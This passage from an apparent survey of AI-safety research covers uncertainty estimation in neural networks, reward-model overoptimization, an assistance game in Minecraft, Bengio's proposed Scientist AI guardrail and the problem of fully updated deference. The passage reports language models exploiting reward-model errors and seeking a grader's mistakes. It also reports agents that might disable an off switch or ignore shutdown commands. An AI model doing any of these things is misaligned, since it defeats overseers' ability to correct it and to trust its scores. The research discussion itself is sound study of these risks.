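An engineer can train an ensemble, which is several copies of the network started from different random parameters, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Mingard and colleagues found a match between training runs and the posterior, which gives this some justification, but the match broke down with noisy labels, and people's preferences between answers are noisy labels. Ensembles are also small. Even if five copies were exact draws from the posterior, there would be a 77% chance that none of them represented a possibility with 5% of the posterior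 weight.

A **Laplace approximation** fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, making it narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply. It works poorly along the flat directions that singular learning theory describes. Suppose two weights multiply each other and the right product is 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the loss has no curvature along the line where one weight rises as fast as the other falls, so the approximation spreads out along that line. But the line includes w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, where the product is 0. The settings with the right product lie on a curve, which a normal distribution can't follow.

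**Dropout.** Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016) that keeping dropout on after training and measuring how much the outputs vary gives an approximate posterior. Ian Osband pointed out that with a fixed dropout rate the variation needn't shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a model has one weight, which dropout sets to zero half of the time and doubles otherwise. If the target is always 1 and the loss is squared error, the model settles where half of its outputs are 0 and half are 1, whether it trains on ten examples or a million.

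In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband and colleagues give a network an extra random input, so that its forecast changes with the value of that input. They judge the network by its joint forecasts of several outcomes. A fair coin and a coin with either two heads or two tails both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, but the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. An agent needs to tell these cases apart because asking a question helps only when the uncertainty comes from ignorance. A small add-on to an ordinary network outperformed ensembles of hundreds of members on this measure. Far from the training data, though, how much the forecasts vary depends mostly on how the engineers designed and initialized the add-on, which may not match any prior they would endorse.

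Even the exact posterior may not be what engineers want. Wenzel and colleagues, in *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), sampled from a tempered version:

p(w | data) ∝ [ P(data | w) × P(w) ]^(1/T)

Bayes' rule corresponds to a temperature of T = 1. At T = 1, their networks predicted worse than networks trained with ordinary SGD. They predicted better than SGD with cold posteriors, where T is well below 1. At T = 0.1, beliefs of 60% and 40% become 98% and 2%, which would be enough to make the agent in the example stop asking.

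Researchers disagree about why cooling helps. Laurence Aitchison argued that image datasets keep only pictures whose labels several people agreed on, so each label provides more evidence than a single observation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used 512 specialized processors to sample much more accurately. Their method outperformed ordinary training even without cooling, and they traced much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. This suggests that the problem comes more from a probability model that doesn't match how people collect and process the data than from Bayes' rule.

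Izmailov's accurate samples also did surprisingly badly on corrupted images. If a pixel is black in every training image, the data don't constrain its weight, so the weight is as random under the posterior as under the prior. Noise in that pixel then disrupts the prediction. Unconstrained weights are uncertain for the same reason the lava's value was uncertain in inverse reward design. Their randomness makes a classifier that averages over the samples less accurate, but it could help an agent that treats disagreement between the samples as a reason to stop.

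### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar data

Good calibration is fairly easy to get on held-out data from the same source as the training data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) showed that large image classifiers were overconfident, and that dividing their raw scores by a single fitted number removed most of the problem. The same correction works for a reward model that gives each answer a score r and forecasts that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). A forecast of 95% corresponds to a score gap of 2.94, and 60% to a gap of 0.41. If the model forecasts 95% where people prefer A only 60% of the time, and it exaggerates every gap by the same factor, dividing all its scores by about 7 fixes its forecasts.

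The correction from rescaling may not carry over to other data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) compared many uncertainty methods under increasing distortion of the inputs. Calibration got worse for every method as the distortion grew. Rescaling had worked well on held-out data, but under distortion it did much worse than ensembles, the most robust method overall.

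An agent can cause distribution shift through its own choice of actions. Suppose a network gives a 95% chance of success to each of 1,000 held-out actions, and 950 succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. If the 50 failures share a feature that makes them look especially profitable, an agent that picks the most profitable-looking actions will pick mostly failures. Calibration on held-out data therefore doesn't justify acting on a 95% forecast for actions chosen by an optimizing agent.

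### Reward models under optimization

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human and labelled the training data for smaller reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large one's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the large model's score fitted

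R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and a and b are fitted constants. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the score would peak at d = 5 and be back where it started at d = 10. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline.

If the reward model's errors were normally distributed and as large as the real differences between answers, about half of each apparent gain would be real, so quality would keep rising. The decline in quality therefore suggests that errors are larger or more systematic for unusual answers. One possible reason, a conjecture from singular learning theory, is that reward models learn simple rules such as preferring long answers.

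*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tried to prevent the decline with an ensemble of five reward models, using the same kind of setup with 25% of the labels wrong. Each answer was scored either by the lowest score in the ensemble or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Under the lowest-score rule, an answer that all five models score at 4 beats one that a single model scores at 9 and the other four score at 1. With best-of-n sampling, the ensemble methods practically eliminated overoptimization and improved the final score by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, they worked best when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

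In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models make a language model less able to exploit reward errors but do not eliminate the problem. Reward models that performed equally well on held-out data gave very different scores once a language model was optimized against them, so combining them helped. Ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some errors appeared in every member, and the language model learned to exploit them. In a task about helpful answers, for example, it drifted towards writing lists.

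*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang et al., 2024) applies a Laplace approximation to a small set of trainable weights added to a fixed language model, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each reward score. This reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Because the language model's own weights stay fixed, however, the method can't capture uncertainty about what they learned.

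Newer work relies more on fresh data. Lorenz Wolf and colleagues found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that overoptimization tends to decrease when researchers repeatedly collect preferences on the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model, but each further round brings a smaller improvement. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Alexander Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to find bad, unusual answers that reward models rate highly. It succeeded against a reward model with 340 billion parameters, which is strong evidence that scale alone doesn't fix the problem. Adding these answers to the training data made reward models more robust. The 2026 tests by Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 model's behaviour became increasingly sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted, and such a model is more likely to look for the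 grader's mistakes.

### An assistant that plans under uncertainty

Uncertainty about goals has worked well in at least one fairly complex environment. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game, in which an assistant and a person share a reward that only the person knows. The person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work.

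A network takes the history of play as input and predicts which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves, and the assistant learns to choose moves that do well in the search. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network's predictions with log loss on a set of example houses, so by the argument for meta-training, the ideal prediction is a posterior with that set as its prior. They had to add a term to keep the network from overfitting to the houses it had seen most recently.

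PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method without a separate forecast, learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost reward. Training it only on the reward from blocks it placed itself helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from acting. Their main comparison tested each assistant with a simulated person on 1,000 episodes.

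| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates a person building alone | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained on an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on the expert and 4.0 for the expert. The higher-rated assistant also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

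The task is much easier than most safety problems, because the houses people built resembled the training houses and a wrong block loses one point. The experiment measured helpfulness and didn't include an off switch. The forecasts also give a separate probability for each place, so if a house is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, they can show 50% for every block but not that the blocks must match. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with task descriptions as the hidden goals, so that the assistant has a reason to ask clarifying questions.

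### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes this "Scientist AI" as a guardrail that would block an agent's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high. If a scenario's probability is effectively zero, the chance of harm given that scenario is undefined, so the guardrail has to default to refusing.

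The central component is a Predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Its training text marks statements with their context, so that a claim somebody made doesn't count as a fact. *AI Safety* (2026) also describes "consequence-invariant" training, which is meant to keep the Predictor from learning to choose forecasts for their effects.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm behind a guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper assumes that such patterns are rare among randomly initialized networks and that training doesn't directly reward them. This counting argument favours safety, but like the counting argument for scheming, it depends on how training weights the possibilities. If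 a Predictor independently underestimated the risk on each of 20 questions with probability 10%, it would do so on all 20 with probability 10^−20. But a single mistaken concept could affect all 20 answers, and the shared errors in reward-model ensembles show that such mistakes occur. The proof covers only dangers that arise inside the Predictor, and people could still use the Predictor as part of an agent.

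Bengio started the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for researchers, computing infrastructure and a Berlin office. LawZero describes Scientist AI as still in development, so the case for it is mostly theoretical.

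### When the agent becomes certain

An agent that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1, and the person never makes mistakes. If the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.25, the robot's incentive to wait falls from 0.083 to about 0.000002, so almost any drawback to waiting outweighs it. In the game studied by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

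One reply is that a calibrated agent becomes confident only when it is usually right, so there is little left to correct. This is sound if the agent is calibrated in the situations it meets, but evidence from networks under distribution shift makes that doubtful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still lack a fact the person has, so waiting can be useful even without uncertainty about goals. This argument weakens as AI systems come to know more than the people supervising them.

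An agent's confidence is more dangerous when it gives the true reward a prior probability of zero. Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth either +10 or +6, with equal probability, when it is really worth −20. The robot models human error as before, with β = 10. If a person objects, its estimate falls only from 8 to about 7.7, because it explains the objection mostly as a mistake. No number of objections can bring its estimate below 6. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) similarly shows that errors in an agent's prior or its set of possible rewards can lead it to ignore a shutdown command.

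Giving the truth a little prior weight changes this. If the robot assigns a 1% chance to −20 and 99% to +10, three objections raise the chance of −20 to 26%, which makes waiting the better choice again. Pessimistic agents use the same remedy when they include a catastrophic version of the world among their hypotheses. For this to work, the hypotheses must at least approximately include the truth, and the agent must take their small probabilities seriously. Broader hypotheses also give the agent more reasons to refuse harmless actions.

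Bengio and colleagues consider what happens if the true theory is missing. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories whose predictions come closest to the truth. This preserves the prediction of ordinary observations but not the bound on harm, because a theory that is badly wrong about accidents can fit accident-free data as well as any other. Bengio and colleagues hope to replace complete theories with partial ones, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, but they leave bounds for these as an open problem.
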